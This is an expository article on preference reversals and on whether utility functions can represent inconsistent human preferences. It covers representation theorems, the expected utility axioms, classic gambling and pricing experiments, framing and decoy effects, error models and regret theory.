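# Preference reversals, and whether a coherent utility function can model inconsistent human preferences

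## Preferences, utility functions and coherence

Economists and decision theorists often describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. This works only if the person's preferences are consistent. Experiments since 1971 have shown that many people rank the same two options in opposite orders depending on how the experimenter asks the question, which psychologists call preference reversal. Whether a utility function can still model such a person depends on the conditions preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them, and these conditions can be stated exactly.

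### Preference relations

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a person's preferences as answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options, the person ticks one of three boxes: the first is better, the second is better, or the two are equally desirable (indifference). These answers form the person's preference relation, which records the order of the options but not how strongly the person prefers one to another.

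A preference relation is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people live to sixty. Many thoughtful people would have no answer, which is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two options will take whichever comes with an extra penny, while someone who can't compare them may still be unable to after a penny is added to one.

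Transitivity seems more natural, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that people tend to be embarrassed when someone points out that they have broken it, but it is still easy to break. Their online questionnaire has 36 questions about nine holiday packages, each with a city, a hotel rating, a food rating and a price. Of roughly 1,300 sets of answers collected by April 2018, only 15% contained no violation. Nine packages make 84 triples, or sets of three, and the median respondent was inconsistent on six of them. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent on one triple in which two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the features listed in a different order. Almost everyone recognised those two as equally good, yet many ranked them differently against a third, slightly cheaper weekend. The questionnaire is exhausting by design, so the 15% figure is a poor guide to everyday behaviour,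 but the Paris case is still telling because only the order of the description changed.

### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function can represent preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* gives each option a score equal to the number of options it beats or ties, including itself.

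Suppose someone prefers Thai food to Italian, is indifferent between Italian and Greek, and prefers either of those to a burger. Each food's score is the number of foods it beats or ties with, including itself. Thai scores 4, Italian and Greek each score 3, and the burger scores 1. These scores match every preference the person stated.

This works for any complete, transitive relation. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x also beats or ties everything that y beats or ties, so x's score can't be lower. If x is strictly better, its score is higher because it also includes x itself, which y does not beat or tie. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases.

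No utility function can represent cyclic preferences. If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself. The counting recipe also fails, because each option beats one other and ties itself, so all three score 2. Equal scores mean indifference, but the person has a strict preference within each pair. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, points out that three observed choices, one from each pair, are enough to produce this problem, although any two of them are consistent.

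Blanks cause a different failure. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so a single utility function always delivers a verdict, including on pairs where the person has none. (Some theorists therefore represent incomplete preferences with a whole set of utility functions.)

The theorem also holds for an infinite set of options if they can be listed one by one. For larger infinite sets, it usually needs a continuity condition, roughly that preferences don't jump when options change by tiny amounts. The standard counterexample is a person who ranks options by one continuously varying feature and uses a second only to break exact ties. That ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it.

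The numbers that the counting recipe produces mean little beyond their order. In *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean gives the example of a person who picks Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats and Kit Kats over crisps. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 100, 10 and −100. Any change to the numbers that keeps their order gives an equally good utility function, which is why economists call it ordinal. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether this person likes Kit Kats twice as much as crisps.

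### Gambles and the expected utility axioms

A person's ranking of prizes is not enough to rank gambles by their average utility. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another an even chance of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the utilities are only ordinal, we can relabel the 5 as a 10 without changing the order of the prizes, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5 against 3.

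The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern solved this in 1944 by starting from preferences over gambles with known probabilities. Their theorem requires these preferences to meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles as well as to sure things. Continuity requires that if a person ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, a gamble between B and C is at least as good as a gamble between A and C with the same probability of C.

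Each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, if and only if the preferences meet all four conditions. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem also assumes that people treat a gamble whose prizes are further gambles as equivalent to the simple gamble with the same overall chances. Preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive and, where risk is involved, satisfy these axioms.

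An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how utilities can be derived from preferences. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. We then offer a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance is ¾, the lottery's expected utility is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾, so Bangkok's utility must also be ¾.

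From that one answer, we can work out many preferences the person hasn't been asked about. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff has expected utility ½ × ¾ + ½ × 1 = 0.875, while an 80% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, has 0.8. So if the person's preferences are coherent, they prefer the first gamble.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, like a thermometer's. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4, still three quarters of the way up, and predicts the same choices. Changing the scale preserves the ratio between gaps. Measured by the risks this person will take, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The numbers do not show how good any of the trips is in absolute terms. They also don't allow comparisons between people, because two travellers with identical utilities might feel differently about Cardiff,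 with one loving it and the other finding it only the least bad option. The theorist constructs the numbers to fit existing preferences. They do not measure pleasure, which is what nineteenth-century economists had wanted utility to measure.

Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. Most people would deny this, but the same people will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence, the other new axiom, has been much more controversial because of an example that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version below, an organiser draws one of a hundred tickets at random.

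| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1 because gamble 2 is a sure thing. They also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4 because both are risky and gamble 3 has the bigger prize. If we write out the expected utilities and cancel the terms that the two gambles in each pair share, the first preference requires 0.34 u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires the opposite. So no assignment of utilities to the three prizes fits both preferences.

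People with Allais's preferences may still have a complete and transitive ranking of gambles, but no assignment of utilities to the prizes gives expected utilities that match it. Many of them see nothing wrong with their choices even after hearing the argument, and decision theorists disagree about whether the choices are wrong.

### Statements, choices and prices

So far we have taken the comparisons as given, but in practice someone has to collect them, either by asking people what they prefer or by watching what they do.

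Stated preferences are answers to questions. They can cover things no one can choose, such as tomorrow's weather or life three thousand years ago, but a careless answer has no consequences for the respondent. The alternative is to infer preferences from choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states. That definition almost guarantees completeness, because a person facing two options has to end up with something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), most economists did not adopt Samuelson's definition, and most philosophers also treat a preference as a judgement that helps to explain a choice.

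A person's choice doesn't always reveal a preference. Dean gives the example of buying a bottle in a large wine shop. It is almost certainly not his favourite of all the wines there, because he hasn't looked at every shelf. Similarly, someone who doesn't care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle will still buy one colour, and an observer would be wrong to infer a preference for it. Inferring a preference from a choice requires assuming that the person considered all the options and picked the one she thought best. This is a substantive model of the person, and it might be false.

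A third approach is to ask people for their minimum selling price, the smallest sum for which they say they would give up an option. In an ordinary market, sellers have an incentive to name a higher price because it may raise the buyer's offer. *Measuring utility by a single-response sequential method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) introduced a procedure that removes this incentive, and experimenters have used it widely since.

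*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes a procedure for finding the lowest price at which a person would sell a gamble. The experimenter tells the person to imagine that they own the right to play the gamble, and asks for their lowest selling price. A random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person sells the gamble for the amount offered. Otherwise they play it.

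Suppose the seller is indifferent between playing the gamble and having £3. If she states £4, the overstatement matters only when the offer is between £3.01 and £3.99, because she then keeps the gamble when she would have preferred the money. If she states £2, the understatement matters only when the offer is between £2 and £2.99, because she then sells the gamble for less than it is worth to her. Stating £3 avoids both mistakes. She cannot gain by bluffing, because her figure determines whether she sells but does not affect the device's offer.

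The argument depends on an unstated premise that, according to Braga, apparently went unnoticed for more than a decade. By naming a price, the seller chooses a larger gamble, in which chance first determines the offer and then, if the offer is below her price, the original gamble takes place. Stating her true price is best for her only if she ranks £3.50 against the original gamble the same way when both are part of the larger one. This premise is the independence axiom again, and Allais's example is a reason to doubt that everybody satisfies it.

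If people state their minimum selling prices honestly, those prices imply a ranking of the gambles. If someone's minimum selling price is $5 for one gamble and $3 for another, they are indifferent between the first gamble and $5, prefer $5 to $3, and are indifferent between $3 and the second gamble. By transitivity, they prefer the first gamble to the second, so they should pick it when choosing between the two.

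That "ought" relies on procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent methods of asking reveal the same ranking. Standard economic theory has mostly taken it for granted. Braga makes it explicit and builds it into the definition of rational choice. On this definition, people evaluate the consequences of their possible acts, and the evaluation doesn't depend on the process that leads from the act to the consequence. If someone enjoys haggling, the enjoyment counts as one of the consequences, so the assumption still holds.

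Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee procedure invariance. A person's choices could produce one complete and transitive ranking of the options, and their selling prices a different one. Each ranking would have its own utility function, and the axioms do not determine which function represents the person's preferences.

This matters in practice to designers of AI systems, because a user's utility function would give a system one quantity to maximise and settle every trade-off. A travel assistant with such a function could weigh a cheaper flight against an earlier arrival, or a likely delay against a small chance of a missed connection, without asking the traveller each time. It could also rank itineraries the traveller has never seen. But if a function fitted to the traveller's choices disagreed with one fitted to the prices they put on the options, the assistant might book a different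 trip depending on which function the designer used.

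## What a preference reversal is

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to produce preference reversals between choices and prices on purpose. They had found earlier that people's choices between gambles mostly followed the chances of winning, while the prices people put on gambles mostly followed the sums of money involved. If that was right, it should be possible to build a pair of gambles such that people would pick one and put a higher price on the other. Their example was this pair:

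| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

The P bet offers a high chance of a modest prize, and the $ bet offers a low chance of a large one. Their average payoffs are almost equal. If someone would rather play the P bet but sets a higher minimum selling price on the $ bet, Lichtenstein and Slovic call this a predicted reversal. If someone picks the $ bet but sets a higher price on the P bet, the reversal is unpredicted. Both are inconsistent, but Lichtenstein and Slovic counted them separately because their idea explains only the predicted kind.

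### The experiments of 1971 and 1973

Lichtenstein and Slovic began with 173 male undergraduates and imaginary gambles. The students chose between the bets in each pair and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time and named a minimum selling price for each. Over six pairs with no bets in common, they chose the P bet about half the time. They priced the P bet above the other bet far less often, and 70% of them never did. As a result, 127 of the 173 students set a higher price on the other bet every time they had chosen a P bet. Unpredicted reversals, which ran in the opposite direction, were rare, and 144 students never made one.

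A second experiment used 49 pairs of bets and buying prices, meaning the most a person would pay to play. A third used selling prices again, this time with real play. The table gives the share of all answers in each combination.

| | Chose P, priced P higher | Chose P, priced $ higher | Chose $, priced P higher | Chose $, priced $ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imagined (173 people) | 8.5% | 42.5% | 3.1% | 45.9% |
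| Buying prices, imagined (66 people) | 26.1% | 27.1% | 12.7% | 34.1% |
| Selling prices, real play (14 people) | 25.0% | 32.1% | 4.8% | 38.1% |

Buying prices produced fewer predicted reversals and more unpredicted ones than selling prices did, probably because people ask more as sellers than they offer as buyers, especially for $ bets. Selling prices for $ bets were on average $3.56 above the bet's average result, while buying prices were 4 cents below it.

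Lichtenstein and Slovic note in a footnote that selling prices produced more reversals than buying prices, even though expected utility theory permits some reversals with buying prices and none with selling prices. Someone who pays for a bet subtracts the payment from every outcome, so a buyer evaluates a slightly different gamble from the one she chose or rejected. A person who maximizes expected utility could therefore choose the P bet and still offer more for the $ bet.

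The 49 pairs also varied enough to show that different features of a bet affected choices and prices. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the P bet did. The losses had no such effect on prices. The larger the $ bet's prize was relative to the P bet's, the more often people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio was almost uncorrelated with their choices (−0.03). In one pair, the $ bet had both a much larger prize ($9.20 against $1.10) and a larger possible loss ($2.00 against 10 cents), and 40 of the 66 people reversed on it.

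In the experiment with real play, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. They tested 14 students individually, used a roulette wheel to play the bets, and paid out between 80 cents and $8. Each student made every choice three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The students then named selling prices, also three times, under Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's random-offer procedure, with a long explanation of why an honest price was in their interest. Only the final answers counted. Six of the 14 reversed every time they had chosen a P bet, and five more did so sometimes. The sample was small, and the reminders may have encouraged some students to repeat their earlier answers, but the reversals are hard to attribute to haste or boredom.

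In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where people gambled with their own money, and again found reversals.

### Grether and Plott

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott disliked this result, which suggested that, if it held up, people might not be maximising anything, even in very simple choices. In *Economic Theory of Preference and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they say they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics.

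Grether and Plott considered several ways the earlier results might have been an artefact. Students might not bother to think about imaginary bets, so they paid one group a flat fee and the other according to the outcome of one decision drawn at random. Because only one decision counted, nobody could become bolder by growing richer during the session. A forced choice might hide indifference, so participants could answer that they didn't care which bet they got. People might quote high selling prices out of a habit of bargaining, so in a second experiment some participants instead named the sum of money they considered exactly as good as the bet, with no mention of selling. Students might also suspect psychologists of tricking them, but they were presumably less likely to suspect two economists.

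The reversals survived all of this. These are the results for the flat-fee and paid groups:

| | Chose the P bet | Of these, priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet | Of these, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 127 | 71 (56%) | 130 | 14 (11%) |
| Paid by results | 99 | 69 (70%) | 174 | 22 (13%) |

Grether and Plott also give a five-line argument for why these answers contradict standard theory. Here s(P) and s($) are a person's minimum selling prices for the two bets.

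1. The person is indifferent between s(P) in cash and the P bet, by the definition of a minimum selling price.
2. The person is indifferent between the $ bet and s($) in cash, for the same reason.
3. The person prefers the P bet to the $ bet, because they chose it.
4. So the person prefers s(P) in cash to s($) in cash, by transitivity.
5. So s(P) is greater than s($), because people prefer more money to less.

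Someone who chooses the P bet but asks $3.80 for it and $5 for the $ bet contradicts line 5. Taken at face value, their answers imply that they would rather have $3.80 than $5. People prefer more money to less, so at least one of the other lines must be wrong. The person's preferences may not be transitive, or they may not value a bet and the price they state for it equally. We cannot tell which from the derivation, so later experimenters had to design new tests to find out.

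Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, shows that Grether and Plott's data are not safe evidence that paying people by results strengthens preference reversal. With payment, the share of P-bet choices that prices contradicted rose from 56% to 70% because participants chose the P bet less often. The number of these predicted reversals hardly changed, from 71 out of 257 choices (28%) to 69 out of 273 (25%). Unpredicted reversals rose from 5% of all choices to 8%. If we measure the effect as the excess of predicted over unpredicted reversals, payment reduced it from 22 percentage points to 17.

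Reversal rates calculated separately for the people who chose each bet can be quite misleading. In a small example based on Braga's model, a hundred people all prefer the $ bet, but they make random mistakes 20% of the time when choosing and 20% of the time when pricing. Twenty of them will choose the P bet by mistake, and 16 of those twenty will then price the $ bet higher, a reversal rate of 80%. Of the eighty who choose the $ bet, 16 will price the P bet higher, a rate of only 20%. Random mistakes alone produce 16 reversals in each direction, even though the difference between the rates looks like strong evidence of a systematic effect.

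Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz go further than Braga in *Preference Reversals*. They re-examined the existing experiments and found that incentives make behaviour more consistent by bringing choices and prices closer together in the aggregate. Payment does not eliminate the reversals, but there is no good evidence that it makes them worse.

### Reversals as a date approaches

People can also reverse their ranking of two payments because time passes. Suppose a person values a future payment at its amount divided by (1 + 0.1 × the number of days until it arrives), and can choose between $50 on a certain date and $80 ten days later.

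| When the person compares them | Value of the $50 | Value of the $80 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the $50 is due | 50 ÷ 4 = 12.5 | 80 ÷ 5 = 16 | $80 |
| On the day the $50 is due | 50 ÷ 1 = 50 | 80 ÷ 2 = 40 | $50 |

A month ahead, the person plans to wait for the $80. On the day itself, they take the $50. With these numbers, the switch comes a little less than a week before the $50 is due. Waiting ten more days divides the value by 2 when the $50 is available today, but only by 1.25 when the $50 is a month away.

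This can't happen to someone who discounts at a constant rate. If each day of waiting takes 4% off a payment's value, ten days take off about a third, whenever those ten days begin. The $80 is then worth about $53 on the day the $50 is due, so the person prefers the $80 on that day and at every earlier date. A less patient person, who discounts at 5% a day, prefers the $50 at every date.

Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, found that nearly all their participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both came closer. Someone who says today that they prefer $50 now to $80 in ten days, but $80 in forty days to $50 in thirty, has compared two different pairs of options, so a single utility function over dated payments can represent both preferences. The person contradicts their earlier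 preference only if, thirty days later, they choose the $50 over the same $80. Experimenters who vary the delays within a session, instead of waiting a month, assume that people's choices about immediate rewards today match the ones they will make later. That's usually reasonable, but a student who is short of money this week may not be short next month.

### Joint and separate evaluation

A second difference between choosing and pricing is that people choose between two bets while looking at both, but usually price a bet while looking at it alone. A student in the roulette experiment described this difference when he tried to explain to Lichtenstein and Slovic why his answers disagreed. He said that when he saw the $ bet alone, its worth to him changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

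Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish the evaluation scale from the evaluation mode. The scale is the kind of answer people give, such as a choice, a price or a rating. The mode is whether they see the options side by side (joint evaluation) or one at a time (separate evaluation). Lichtenstein and Slovic changed both at once, but changing either one is enough to produce a reversal. In an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson that Hsee and colleagues describe, everyone saw the products together and only the scale changed. People asked to choose a microwave favoured a $139 Goldstar, while people asked to rate how likely they were to buy each one favoured a $179 Panasonic.

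Hsee's hiring study instead kept the scale the same and changed the mode. Participants imagined owning a consulting firm and needing a programmer who could write in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Every participant stated the salary they would pay. Those who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Those who saw only the experienced candidate offered $26,800, and those who saw only the one with better grades offered $32,700.

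Hsee and colleagues explain this by how easy each feature is to judge without a comparison. Students know that 4.9 out of 5 is an excellent average, but few know whether 70 KY programs is a lot. When they see the candidates together, they can easily tell that one has seven times the experience of the other.

They tested this idea with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All participants learned that lower distortion was better, and half of them also learned that most players on the market fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. These were the average prices people said they would pay:

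| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range given, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| No range given, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Adding one sentence about the market removed the reversal. This supports the explanation, but it also makes this kind of reversal less troubling for utility functions. Someone who doesn't know whether 0.01% distortion is good can't sensibly pay extra for it. Seeing a second player gives them information, which should change the price they will pay even if their tastes are entirely stable.

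Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for the reversals in *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998), where one option was better than the other in every way that mattered. In one experiment, a shop was selling off two sets of dinnerware. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had seven more usable pieces. People who saw both sets would pay $32.03 for the larger and $29.70 for the smaller. People who saw only one set would pay $23.25 for the larger and $32.69 for the smaller. Buyers don't need to know the market price of dinnerware to see that seven extra usable pieces don't make a set worse. The same thing happened with ice cream. People shown a single serving would pay $2.26 for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup, but only $1.66 for 8 ounces in a cup too big for it.

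As Hsee points out, though, nobody in these experiments knowingly preferred the worse option. Different people saw each set, and only the experimenter could see that the worse one was priced higher. In the experiments with bets, a single person can choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, whereas here the reversal is between the averages of separate groups. We can draw conclusions about individuals from it only because random assignment should have made the groups alike.

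The effect seems robust. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk abstract from a psychology conference, summarises a replication with 403 participants. The lesser option again did better in separate evaluation, by 0.76 standard deviations for the dinnerware (0.97 in the original) and 0.32 for the ice cream (0.74 in the original). The evidence that people favour the better option when they see both was weaker, which is surprising because this was supposed to be the more obvious result.

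Hsee resists treating joint evaluation as the correct method and separate evaluation as the faulty one. Joint evaluation tracks the quality of the options better, but people mostly live with the option they chose, without the alternative beside it. For example, a critic who reads two drafts of a novel may recommend the one readers would enjoy less, because readers will only ever see one draft.

### Framing and context effects

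In a framing effect, people's preferences change when the same options are described differently. The best-known example is from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In one group, 72% of people chose the certain programme. A different group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die for certain, and under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. In this group, 78% chose the gamble.

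Not every reported framing effect is this dependable. Eldar Shafir's *Choosing Versus Rejecting* (1993) compared people who picked the option they wanted with people who picked the one to turn down. With only two options, rejecting one means choosing the other, so both groups should show the same preference. Shafir found that people could both choose and reject an option with striking good and bad points more often than a bland alternative. *Accentuation and compatibility* describes a very close replication with 1,026 participants and eight problems. Two problems gave effects like the original ones, two gave opposite effects and four gave none, for an overall effect of about zero. Each framing effect therefore needs its own evidence, because people do not always respond differently to equivalent wordings.

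In a context effect, the two options and their descriptions stay fixed while the other options on offer change. Suppose a tenant is choosing between a flat at £900 a month with a 20-minute commute and a flat at £700 with a 45-minute commute. The agent then adds a flat at £950 with a 25-minute commute. Nobody should want it, because it is worse than the £900 flat in both respects, but it does have a shorter commute than the £700 flat. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that such a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that is clearly better than it, here the £900 flat.

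If the tenant takes the £700 flat when there are two flats and the £900 flat when there are three, no utility function fits both decisions, because it would have to rank the £700 flat above the £900 flat in one case and below it in the other. Assuming that each tenant's utility function is drawn at random from a fixed collection doesn't help either. Under that model, adding a flat can lower the share of tenants who choose an existing one but can never raise it.

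### Telling a reversal apart from similar things

A person can give inconsistent answers without having two opposed rankings. They might have made a mistake, changed their mind, been indifferent between the options, or had no preference about them at all.

Random error is the most serious rival, and Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote down a model of it. Suppose everyone has an underlying preference, and that a proportion p of these preferences favour the P bet. People report the opposite of their preference with probability r when choosing, and their prices come out in the wrong order with probability s. There are then two routes to a predicted reversal. Someone who truly prefers the P bet can choose correctly and misprice, which has probability p(1 − r)s, or someone who truly prefers the $ bet can choose wrongly and price correctly, which has probability (1 − p)r(1 − s). The other three combinations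 of answers work in the same way. If a, b, c and d are the shares in the four columns of the table of the 1971 results, from left to right, then r and s cancel out and leave

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) ÷ [(a + d) − (b + c)].

The left-hand side is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. For the 173 students, the right-hand side is (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) ÷ (0.544 − 0.456), or about 0.29. It is also above 0.25 in the other two experiments, so no value of p fits any of the three experiments exactly.

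A sample is unlikely to fit the model exactly, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested p = ½, which they took to be the nearest possible value. That value implies that predicted and unpredicted reversals are equally common, which the data clearly rule out. Braga objects that this tests only one value of p, and not the one most favourable to the model. He searched for the values of p, r and s that fit best, and found that p could be as low as 0.12. The model still failed in all three experiments with these values.

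The model of stable preferences plus error does better when money is at stake. For Grether and Plott's flat-fee group, leaving out tied prices, the equations have no solution with error rates between 0 and 1. For the group they paid by results, there is a solution in which the P bet is the true favourite in about 12% of cases, people choose wrongly 32% of the time, and they misorder their prices 8% of the time. Berg and colleagues similarly find in their own reanalysis that, when incentives reward honest answers, this model fits the data as well as any model could.

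The disagreement then depends on whether people really make that many mistakes. Braga considers an error rate of one third in choices implausibly high. If errors come from lapses in which people answer at random, half of those answers will be right by luck, so getting a third of the choices wrong means answering two thirds of them at random. Asking the same people to make the same choices twice would test the error rate directly. If they err independently 32% of the time, they should contradict their earlier choice in more than 40% of the repeats. If they contradict themselves much less often than that, error can't explain the reversals.

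A change of mind is easier to detect because it should last. Someone who chose the P bet but came to prefer the $ bet before the pricing began will choose the $ bet if asked again. So the test is to ask for a choice, then for prices, then for the choice again. If the person chooses the P bet again after pricing the $ bet higher, they haven't changed their mind, and their answer depends on the method.

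People can change their minds about a reversal when someone argues with them. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 roulette players about their reversals and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after the experimenter walked them through a series of trades that would drain their points. The other two refused and insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

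Someone who is indifferent between two bets may choose one and then price the other higher, because they may break the tie differently each time. The imaginary bets gave little sign that indifference explained the reversals. Students rated the strength of their preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Those who chose the P bet and then priced the $ bet higher had given an average rating of 3.10, nearly the same as the 3.06 given by those who chose the P bet and also priced it higher. A stricter test is to add a penny to the bet that the person turned down, which should change the choice of someone who is indifferent but seldom that of someone with a real preference.

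Incomplete preferences are the hardest to tell from a true reversal. A person who has no ranking of the two bets will still give a choice and two prices if the experimenter insists. They might go by the odds when choosing and by the prize when pricing. That would produce reversals in the predicted direction every time, even though the person never held two opposed rankings. Grether and Plott let people say they didn't care which bet they got, but this doesn't show whether a person lacks a ranking, since people might say it both when the bets seem equally good and when they can't compare them.

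A better test would offer separate answers for "equally good" and "I can't say", and follow up with the extra penny, which reliably breaks the tie only for someone who is indifferent. The pricing task needs a similar change, because a single price doesn't show how unsure the person is. The experimenter can instead ask for the highest sum the person would certainly turn down for each bet and the lowest sum they would certainly accept. Suppose the answers are $3.50 and $4 for the P bet, and $2 and $7 for the $ bet. If forced to name one price for each, the person might well say $3.80 for the P bet and $5 for the $ bet. If they also chose the P bet, they would look like a textbook case of preference reversal. But the ranges overlap, so these prices don't rank the bets, and choosing the P bet doesn't contradict them.

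## Why reversals happen

Grether and Plott argue that a person who reverses either has intransitive preferences or states prices that don't match what the bets are worth to them. If their preferences are intransitive, no utility function fits even their choices. If only the prices are off, a utility function may still fit the choices, and we need to find out why the prices differ from what it implies.

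### Intransitive preferences

The best-known theory that permits intransitive preferences is regret theory, which David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. It assumes that people compare what two options would pay in each situation, and that large differences count disproportionately because people dislike learning that the option they turned down would have paid far more. The value of an option therefore depends on the alternative.

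Suppose someone draws one of three equally likely tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ bet | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| P bet | £10 | £10 | £0 |
| Sure sum | £7 | £7 | £7 |

Suppose also that this person squares the difference between two options on each ticket, adds up the squares in favour of each option, and takes the option with the larger total. They take the P bet over the $ bet, because the P bet is £10 ahead on ticket 2 (100) and £8 behind on ticket 1 (64). They take the $ bet over £7, because the bet is £11 ahead on one ticket (121) and £7 behind on two (98). They take £7 over the P bet, because the £7 is £7 ahead on one ticket (49) and £3 behind on two (18).

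These choices form a cycle. The same arithmetic gives minimum selling prices of £7.46 for the $ bet and £5.86 for the P bet, so this person reverses while reporting both their choice and their prices honestly. No utility function over the three options fits them. (Regret theory still uses numbers, but it attaches them to pairs of options.)

If this is the right explanation, people should also show such cycles when they only make choices. In 1991 Loomes and his colleagues did find more cycles in this direction than in the opposite one. But *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) shows that random variation can produce the same imbalance. In its example, people choose each bet half the time when they compare the two, and both bets are worth the same sure sum to them on average. The value they put on the $ bet varies more from one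 occasion to the next, so when they are offered a somewhat larger sure sum, they still take the $ bet 27% of the time but the P bet only 7%. The chance of the cycle that regret theory predicts is then 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%, against 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or about 3%, for the opposite cycle. Finding more cycles in one direction is therefore weak evidence of intransitive preferences.

### The independence axiom

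A person can also have a consistent ranking and still state prices that contradict it, because Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's random-offer procedure rewards honest prices only if the independence axiom holds. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra made this argument in *"Preference Reversal" and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods* (1987). Charles Holt had made a similar argument a year earlier, in *Preference Reversals and the Independence Axiom*, about paying people for one decision drawn at random.

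For example, suppose someone treats a chance p of getting at least a given sum as if it were p^1.3. This person makes both of the popular choices in Allais's example. They value a bet with a single prize at the prize times p^1.3, so a 97% chance of $4 is worth $3.84 to them and a 31% chance of $16 is worth $3.49. They choose the P bet. Now suppose they have to name a selling price for each bet, and the offer is equally likely to be any sum between zero and that bet's prize. The prices that give them the best overall gambles are $3.88 for the P bet and $4.28 for the $ bet.

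A person who places extra value on certainty can price the $ bet higher without changing their preferences. They would give up the $ bet for a certain $4. But when they name their price, an offer of $4 is only one of many possible outcomes, so it lacks that extra value and they ask for more. A function can therefore still represent their ranking of the bets, although it can't be an expected utility function.

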